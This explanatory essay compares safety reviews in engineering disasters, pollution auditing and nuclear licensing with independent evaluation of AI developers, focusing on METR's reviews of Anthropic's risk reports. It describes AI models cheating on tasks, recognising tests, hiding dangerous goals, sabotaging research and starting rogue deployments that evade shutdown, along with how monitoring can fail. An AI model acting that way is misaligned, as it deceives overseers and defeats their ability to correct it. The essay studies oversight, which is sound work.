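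NASA had already delayed the launch five times, and its officials pushed back hard. They later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had some grounds for this, since gas had leaked past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F. They also said the engineers could not prove that the O-rings would fail. Brian Russell, who worked on the boosters at Thiokol, calls this an impossible standard in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation over their engineers' objections.

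A made-up probability shows how much the burden of proof mattered. Suppose the engineers thought a cold launch had a 10% chance of killing the crew. They could not have proved that it would fail, because by their own estimate it would probably succeed. But nobody could have shown that it was safe. The shuttle would therefore fly if the engineers had to prove their case, but the launch would be delayed until warmer weather if the burden fell on the managers.

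The engineers could have made a stronger argument from the data they had. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared all the earlier flights, including those with no O-ring damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

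$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.003$$

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew its dividing line after seeing the data, and most damaged O-rings had still held. It would nevertheless have answered the objection about the flight at 75°F.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol had recommended against it in writing or that the company's engineers still opposed it. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, said the reporting chain did not require him to tell them.

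Better communication that night might have saved the crew, but the joint had been faulty for years. The commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Each time a shuttle returned safely with O-ring damage, further damage seemed less alarming, a gradual acceptance that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called "the normalization of deviance".

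### Columbia's missing photographs

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to find out whether the foam had done serious damage, but managers did not obtain them, partly because nobody had shown that the photographs were necessary. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

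The accident investigators concluded that the engineers had, unusually, been required to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They were even worse off than the Thiokol engineers, who at least had data from earlier flights. Foam had also hit shuttles many times without causing a disaster, so managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people deferred to cumbersome regulations rather than to the fundamentals of safety. It had expected a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the weak and underfunded one the Challenger commission had described.

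### The independent technical authority

The board recommended in August 2003 that NASA take technical requirements away from the managers responsible for launching on time. Board member Stephen Turcotte gave the reason, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The recommendation, as published by Spaceflight Now, called for a new authority that would decide which unexpected events counted as anomalies, verify launch readiness, and have sole power to waive technical standards. NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

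This would have addressed part of what went wrong with Columbia, because the shuttle's managers could not have reclassified foam strikes as routine on their own. The board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before shuttles flew again, and annual reports to Congress afterwards.

NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, who gave named specialists the power to approve or refuse waivers. It soon replaced this system. By 2007 its rules divided technical authority between engineering, safety and medical officials, who could reach the top of the agency without going through programme managers. But much of that authority passed through the directors of NASA's field centres, which depended on the programmes for much of their work. The new system separated technical authority from the programmes less than the board had proposed, though it gave staff a formal way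 to take a disagreement to higher officials.

Such independence can bring objections to the person making the decision, as a disagreement at NASA showed in June 2006. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, knew who objected and why. He decided to launch because he thought the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and neither official appealed. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right.

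### Comparing the causes

Missing information contributed most clearly to the 737 MAX failure, because regulators did not know enough about MCAS to ask the right questions. The final decision-makers on Challenger's launch lacked information that people one or two levels below them had. Nobody had the crucial information about Columbia's wing, because managers had not asked for photographs of it. Missing information does not explain the Nimrod failure, because the reviewers at QinetiQ could have read the reports.

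Divided responsibility made each of these gaps harder to notice. BAE could expect QinetiQ to catch its mistakes, the ministry could rely on both companies, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. Adding reviewers can make a review worse if they rely on each other. Suppose a careful reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a flaw. If three reviewers work carefully and independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will find it. If each relies on the other two and so has only a 10% chance, the combined chance falls to 27%, which is lower than one careful reviewer's chance.

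The organizations were also under pressure to save money and meet deadlines. The Nimrod Review describes a drive to cut military logistics costs by 20% in five years, which distracted staff from airworthiness. Before Challenger, NASA was aiming for 24 shuttle flights a year, and in the 1990s the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40%. But successful projects also have deadlines and tight budgets, so the presence of these pressures before an accident does not show how much they contributed to it. Parts of the Nimrod safety case were rushed even though it took about four years.

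The most consistent of the four causes is that reviewers accepted the author's framing. The Nimrod's reviewers began by believing it was safe, and the FAA's assumed that pilots would respond correctly. NASA's managers treated earlier flights with damaged O-rings or foam strikes as evidence that the next flight would be safe. These examples fit Leveson's criticism that safety cases draw reviewers into their authors' way of thinking. Haddon-Cave quotes a similar complaint from Major Holden, a former railway inspector, who told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

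Investigators already know which assumption turned out to be fatal, so it looks more obvious to them than it did to the reviewers. They also study accidents far more often than successes. Many reviewers may have accepted equally doubtful assumptions about systems that never failed.

### Would more independence have been enough?

More independence would probably have helped the Thiokol engineers most. Their managers, who had a customer to please, could overrule them. If the engineers had been able to stop the launch themselves, Challenger would not have flown that morning. But an independent official who shared NASA's view that doubters must prove that a launch would fail would have let it fly. The Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf might also have spoken more freely if Boeing could not have punished them.

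It would have done less for the FAA's own staff, who already worked for a separate organisation but needed more expertise and better information. The international reviewers did not think extensive delegation was unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed sufficiently involved. If the FAA had simply taken the work back from Boeing, its engineers would have had more to do and still not have understood MCAS.

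QinetiQ, a separate company with the title of independent adviser, is the clearest counterexample, because it failed by not doing the work. How the ministry paid its advisers may have mattered, but a different contract would have helped only if someone had read the reports as a result.

Some of Haddon-Cave's recommendations increased independence and others reduced it. He wanted an independent authority for military airworthiness, and UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government agreed to create one. He also wanted the armed forces to stop outsourcing safety cases, rename them "risk cases", and give the people who flew and maintained the aircraft a major role in writing them. Those people depended on the RAF for their jobs, but they knew how the Nimrod behaved in service, and they would be aboard if the safety case was wrong.

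## Who should pay the challenger?

Reviewers can become much more honest when the company they review no longer hires and pays them, and when somebody else repeats part of their work. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure what the plant released into the air and water. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements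 they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to about half of 473 plants for two years, as described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

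The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of them. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

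Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit or cut off its power, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. More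 honest audits might not have reduced pollution at all if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures as a package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, because an unchecked auditor could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. Repeat checks alone would also have been weak, because auditors known for leniency would still have won business.

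The auditors' job was also closer to checking than to challenge. They measured pollution against a fixed limit, and a second team could soon verify their measurements. Nobody can do the same for the claim that an AI model will not deceive its overseers. As a partial substitute, whoever commissions a review could secretly change something, perhaps by planting a flaw in a safety case, and see whether the reviewer reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite this idea from economic theory. The lesson about hiring applies to AI more easily, because a reviewer in any field who wants another contract has a reason to please the client.

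### Paying for opposition

Intervenors in a reactor case have a different problem, because nobody hires them. If their lawyers and experts worked 1,000 hours on a case, about a third of the hours the NRC expects an applicant to spend, the bill would be $250,000 at a hypothetical rate of $250 an hour.

The federal government pays none of the intervenors' costs in Nuclear Regulatory Commission proceedings. The commission decided against funding them in 1976. Congress has since banned such funding in the agency's spending laws, and a 1992 act extended the ban to later ones. Intervenors therefore depend on donations, their members' savings and experts who will work for little pay. The lack of funding discourages people from objecting merely to earn fees. But it also means that a serious flaw in a nuclear plant near a poor town may go unchallenged, because few towns can count on help from an expert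 like the MIT physicist Henry Kendall.

Canada pays some participants in advance. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, has run a participant funding programme since 2011. Applicants explain what they would contribute, and a committee separate from the commission's staff recommends whom to fund. Awards are usually in the tens of thousands of Canadian dollars or less, which may pay for an expert report but not for a long legal dispute. The money comes early enough to be useful, but the regulator makes the final decision about which of its critics to fund. Participants also normally get only a short time to speak and can't cross-examine the company's witnesses.

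California's Public Utilities Commission, which sets the prices that private power companies charge, can award an intervenor its reasonable costs after a decision, including lawyers and experts at market rates. To qualify, the intervenor must give early notice of its claim, show that taking part would cause significant financial hardship, and make a "substantial contribution" to the decision. This generally means that the commission adopted at least part of the intervenor's factual, legal or policy argument. The power company pays the award and recovers the money from its customers. Awards total millions of dollars a year.

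California's test favors useful objections over long ones, but it makes the intervenor bear the financial risk. Suppose a group spends $250,000 and has a 40% chance of getting it all back, and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected loss is $150,000, so it may drop an objection that is unlikely to succeed, even one about a disastrous flaw, and argue a safer point. It may also have to wait for its money. The state auditor found in 2013 that the commission generally followed the law in making awards but often missed its 75-day deadline for deciding them. The commission also judges whether an argument contributed to its own decision, so an intervenor may get nothing for an argument the commission wrongly rejected.

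An agency could combine the two approaches by advancing a modest sum for an expert's first report and repaying further costs if the objection proves useful. Someone other than the officials under criticism would still need to decide whether it was useful.

### What AI evaluators live on

Independent AI evaluators mostly started with donors' money. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with $13.6 million in contributions for the whole of 2024. The figures measure different things, because donors may pay their commitments over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that a group of donors promised it about $17 million in October 2024, more than its total contributions for that year.

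METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It was once open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding, according to a post by its founder under the name elizabethbarnes. METR took no payment for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

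An evaluator that refuses cash can still depend on developers. Developers give METR a significant amount of free model use, and only they can provide access to unreleased models. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship" with AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It also disclosed that some staff on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

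OpenAI offers similar help. In November 2026 it signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo the "tools and compute" for independent testing. An evaluator could hardly do the work without them, but a developer that supplies computing power for one review could supply less for the next, much as it could decline to renew a contract.

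Anthropic pays an evaluator directly. In September it chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025, and NPR reports that their other work together promotes business use of Anthropic's products. If Faculty's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they could hurt their own colleagues' sales. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

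This doesn't prove that Faculty will go easy on Anthropic. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. But the arrangement resembles the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

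### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The open letter sets three minimum financial conditions for evaluators who work inside a frontier AI company. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator's organisation. The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with such companies, and should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. The signatories also want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose any remaining conflicts of interest, and explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

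Accenture's sales partnership seems to break the second condition, unless one considers the partnership insignificant. Direct payment alone breaks none of the three conditions, because the letter does not rule out a flat fee.

A flat fee can still depend on the findings in practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and renews the contract 90% of the time after a mild report but only 40% of the time after a harsh one. A harsh report would then reduce the evaluator's expected income next year by $1 million. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive to write mild reports until the plants could no longer choose them. A ban on payment for favourable findings is therefore much weaker if the developer still decides whom to hire next year.

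### Do donors have interests too?

Donors have their own interests too. Many of METR's supporters give because they fear an AI catastrophe, so an evaluator might worry that unalarming findings would make it harder to raise funds. Donors can also have money in the industry. Some of METR's donors follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. He could lose money if METR's findings damaged the company.

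Defenders of philanthropic funding can reply that METR has many donors, and that a foundation rarely has as much at stake in one report as the developer does. There is also some evidence that evaluators outside the companies will report good news. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems do not cheat on their tasks to serve long-term goals. And as Senator Moynihan argued about Team B, choosing doubters can make sense when the job is to find faults.

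This reply works better for individual findings than for the choice of subjects. Donors who worry mainly about loss of control may fund ten studies of it and none of a less dramatic danger, and honest reporting in those ten studies would not make up for the missing research.

### Four sources of money

| Who pays | Why a reviewer might go easy | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under review | A harsh report could cost the next contract | Money arrives quickly, and the developer can choose what to have reviewed |
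| All developers, through a levy | Little reason if an outside body assigns the work, but more if developers control the fund | Developers may lobby to keep the levy small |
| Government | Officials may want the industry to grow | Funding can change with the government |
| Donors | Some donors own shares in AI companies | Donors' concerns influence which dangers get studied |

Public money would free evaluators from depending on developers or donors, but governments do not always provide enough of it. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, says the EU AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards, though it was appealing for donations and so had a reason to stress the gap. Founders Pledge's grants include $500,000 for the nonprofit FAR.AI, partly to develop tests of AI manipulation for the Office. Governments can also cut what they once funded, as President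 Trump's order to shrink the NRC's reactor committee shows.

A levy comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement. Companies have paid jointly for inspection before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. Such an association had a financial reason to be thorough, because it would have to pay if an insured boiler it had passed exploded. An AI evaluator paid from a levy would have no such stake, so someone would still have to check the quality of its work.

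Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could audit a textile plant. NPR reports that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world, and few of them can judge, say, whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. An outside body could pick an evaluator at random from a short list of qualified ones and assign it for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

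The cost need not be an obstacle. The leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars, and 0.5% of $20 billion is $100 million, more than the commitments METR announced in August in total. Developers may find it harder to give up choosing who reviews them than to pay for the reviews.

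## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety arguments?

The evaluation organisation METR said in 2023 that it had not audited anyone. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published reviews of three safety arguments by Anthropic. Each time it agreed that the risk was very low, but by May it had concluded that Anthropic's own evidence was not good enough to show this.

### The pilot report

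Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly weaken safety research or tamper with the data that trains its successors. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its general reasons were that the models were unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

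According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. To check the answers, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

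One item on the list led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought", which developers can read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, it may learn to leave them out, and an innocent-looking chain of thought is then much weaker evidence that the model has none. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. An outsider could hardly have discovered this from the published argument alone.

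METR's main remaining objection was that a model might learn to hide bad goals, or to recognise a test, without writing about it. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because the models' abilities were limited.

Anthropic (2025) replied that it largely agreed with METR's review and the internal one, but did not endorse every concern in them. It thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting.

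### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again called the risk very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version it received on 11 February. METR saw another draft internal review and the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

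METR had two main objections. First, Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios to test the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and METR wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened and how much it mattered. Second, METR knew of misbehaviour that made it doubt the tests. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and detection methods for the two models. Cheating on a programming task is far less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the tests had missed other misbehaviour, some of which might be worse.

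The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous new abilities.

Anthropic's answers persuaded METR to drop or downgrade several other objections, but one answer raised a new doubt. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated this skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

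On 3 March, Anthropic sent METR a revised report, which METR assessed in a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The revision resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument about how dangerous goals might arise focused on reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model with rewards, although other stages of training might also produce such goals. METR was still unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its tests.

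METR accepted the overall conclusion both times, but wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

The survey mattered even more in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which also covered the danger of AI automating research and development. AI systems that could replace large teams of researchers might advance work on weapons, or on AI itself, faster than governments could respond. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

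Anthropic argued roughly that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so it could not fully automate AI research. Because AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, the argument continued, the model was not close to automating those either. Anthropic relied on the survey for the first step because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in February that ruling out this level of ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

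For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review and some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI research. Anthropic's report said that none of the survey participants believed Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would all have chosen this answer, so even a unanimous result would not have shown that the chance was very low.

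The 16 employees did not all agree at first. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then chose the "unlikely" answer. The fifth never answered directly, but Anthropic counted this person as a no because the original reply "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered directly.

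METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it had only summaries of the conversations. But following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey even without pressure. If two of the other 11 employees had also misread the question, in a way that made the model look less capable, Anthropic would have corrected the mistakes that made Opus 4.6 look dangerous and left in the ones that made it look safe.

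The wording may also have influenced people's answers. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that employees could judge the limits of a model they had not used for long. Its own randomised trials on programmers' productivity had given it reasons to distrust what people say about AI's effect on their work.

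A better survey would still have left two weak steps in the argument. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had offered no explicit argument for this. AI could also speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose what to study.

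METR prepared a second version of its review that allowed for two changes it expected Anthropic to make, disclosing the missing answer and specifying that the survey had asked about "modest" software improvements. These changes removed one significant issue and one minor one, but not METR's other objections. METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and either offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let people give any percentage.

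### How a true conclusion can have a failed safety case

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The public had also been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

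A safety case has to justify its conclusion, so it can fail even if the conclusion is true. Suppose the footbridge's builder had argued that the bridge was safe because 16 employees thought it unlikely to collapse. The bridge might then hold heavy crowds for years. But the builder would still have opened it without good evidence, and the same employees might be just as confident about the next bridge, even if it were dangerous.

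The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure can be used to compare how strongly two results support the claim that a model can't replace a researcher. It takes the probability of a result if the claim is true, subtracts the probability if it is false, and divides the difference by the sum of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey like Anthropic's ends with no recorded dissent 90% of the time when a model can't replace a researcher, and 60% of the time when it can. The weight of that result is 0.30 divided by 1.50, or 0.20. Suppose also that months of public use pass without a credible report of automated research 99% of the time when the model can't replace a researcher, but only 20% of the time when it can. The weight of that result is 0.79 divided by 1.19, or about 0.66.

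However, Anthropic did not have evidence from months of public use when it released Opus 4.6. A developer that needs such evidence to justify a release is testing the model's safety by releasing it. This worked out for Opus 4.6, but it would be reckless with a much more capable model that might be dangerous. METR's review did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, and the public record of Opus 4.6 could not have settled whether Mythos Preview was safe.

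Public use is also better evidence about a model's abilities than about its goals, which makes METR's appeal to public experience more convincing for automated research than for sabotage. Many people would like an AI system to do their research, so somebody would probably notice if one could. But a model hiding dangerous goals might have good reason to behave well for months.

METR's labels can obscure how badly an argument has failed. It calls an issue "critical" only if the issue is likely to affect the report's main conclusion. In May it already accepted that conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, so it labelled no issue critical, even though it considered the report's own evidence inadequate. It acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have requested much more information and might have called some issues critical. Separate ratings for the conclusion and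 the argument for it would be easier to understand.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

When METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments, it mostly answered questions that Anthropic had chosen. METR chose its own question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. It asked whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going when people tried to stop it.

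Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR combined this information with its own tests and public research, and sorted the evidence by whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

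This is consistent with METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, where METR agreed that rogue deployments inside Anthropic added little to the risk of catastrophe from that model, because a small rogue deployment that people can shut down is not a catastrophe. By asking how far a rogue deployment could get, METR could warn about something short of catastrophe, and it expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

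An assessment of this kind can also cover models that a company uses internally but has not released. One disadvantage is that it doesn't require the company to defend its own argument. In the reviews, METR could show that a sentence about the survey was wrong and expect Anthropic to correct it. A company that disagreed with the *Frontier Risk Report* could dismiss it as METR's opinion without explaining why its own agents were safe.

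The companies also had less control over what METR published. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the two 2026 reviews but did not. None of the four companies had the right to approve the *Frontier Risk Report*, though they received a draft a week before publication. They could redact or anonymise their confidential information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

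A company could also leave the exercise silently before approving the release of any of its confidential information, so readers of the *Frontier Risk Report* would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left. The earlier terms were better in this respect because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people could have noticed if a review never appeared.

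### Who can demand a review at Anthropic?

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviews the company's risk arguments internally. For the pilot, the team read the unredacted report and commented on the redactions, and Anthropic published the team's review alongside METR's. The team can see more than most outsiders, but its members work for Anthropic.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires internal feedback on every risk report, focused on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, receive this feedback and decide whether the report is adequate. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. The report needs the approval of the board and the Trust only if Anthropic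 relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

External review is mandatory only when the report covers a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable" and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

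METR's experience suggests that being able to read nearly everything in the report doesn't replace a formal review, though the second condition seems based on the assumption that it does. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions about Opus 4.6. METR learned about the training pressure and the missing survey answer by asking Anthropic questions, and a report with no redactions could have left out both.

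If a mandatory review takes place, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Their revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. These terms are better than METR's because they include no general veto. But the reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the chief executive may have approved a deployment before they comment. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs.

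The policy also provides for a roughly annual outside review, which checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures rather than challenging its safety claims.

Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an external review of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions hold. It did not do so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Thezvi thought the Trust should at least request a review next time. METR had found a miscounted answer and several weak steps in one section of the previous report, which seems a good reason to have someone examine the new one.

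### Do voluntary reviews make companies look safer than they are?

Some people worry that voluntary evaluation gives AI companies legitimacy they have not earned. A company can choose its reviewer, decide what to reveal and then cite the review as proof of outside scrutiny. After the May review, for example, the company under review could truthfully say that METR agreed the risk was very low, without mentioning that METR found the company's evidence inadequate.

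METR has published some of the best evidence for this criticism. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. It offered companies the silent exit and objected to relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A commenter on the announcement argued that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need its evaluations. After the 2025 pilot, METR had also acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

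METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these compromises. It describes the four-company exercise as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. It also points out that it had more access and editorial independence than in earlier work. The reviews uncovered errors that Anthropic might not have found alone, and METR's detailed criticism makes it hard to call them a whitewash. By comparison, the outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming argument could criticise it freely but had far less information.

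This reply defends METR's honesty better than it defends the voluntary system. Anthropic let METR publish some embarrassing findings, but METR accepted the main conclusion in each case. METR has not yet told Anthropic that a model already on sale is too dangerous to use, so the reviews don't show whether Anthropic would let it publish such a finding.

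## How free are evaluators who work inside AI companies?

METR found errors in Anthropic's risk reports mainly by reading what the company sent and asking questions about it. Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic, with access close to that of the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, on narrower terms that vary by evaluator.

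### Summer visits and a September pledge

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to stress-test the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose those redactions on their own.

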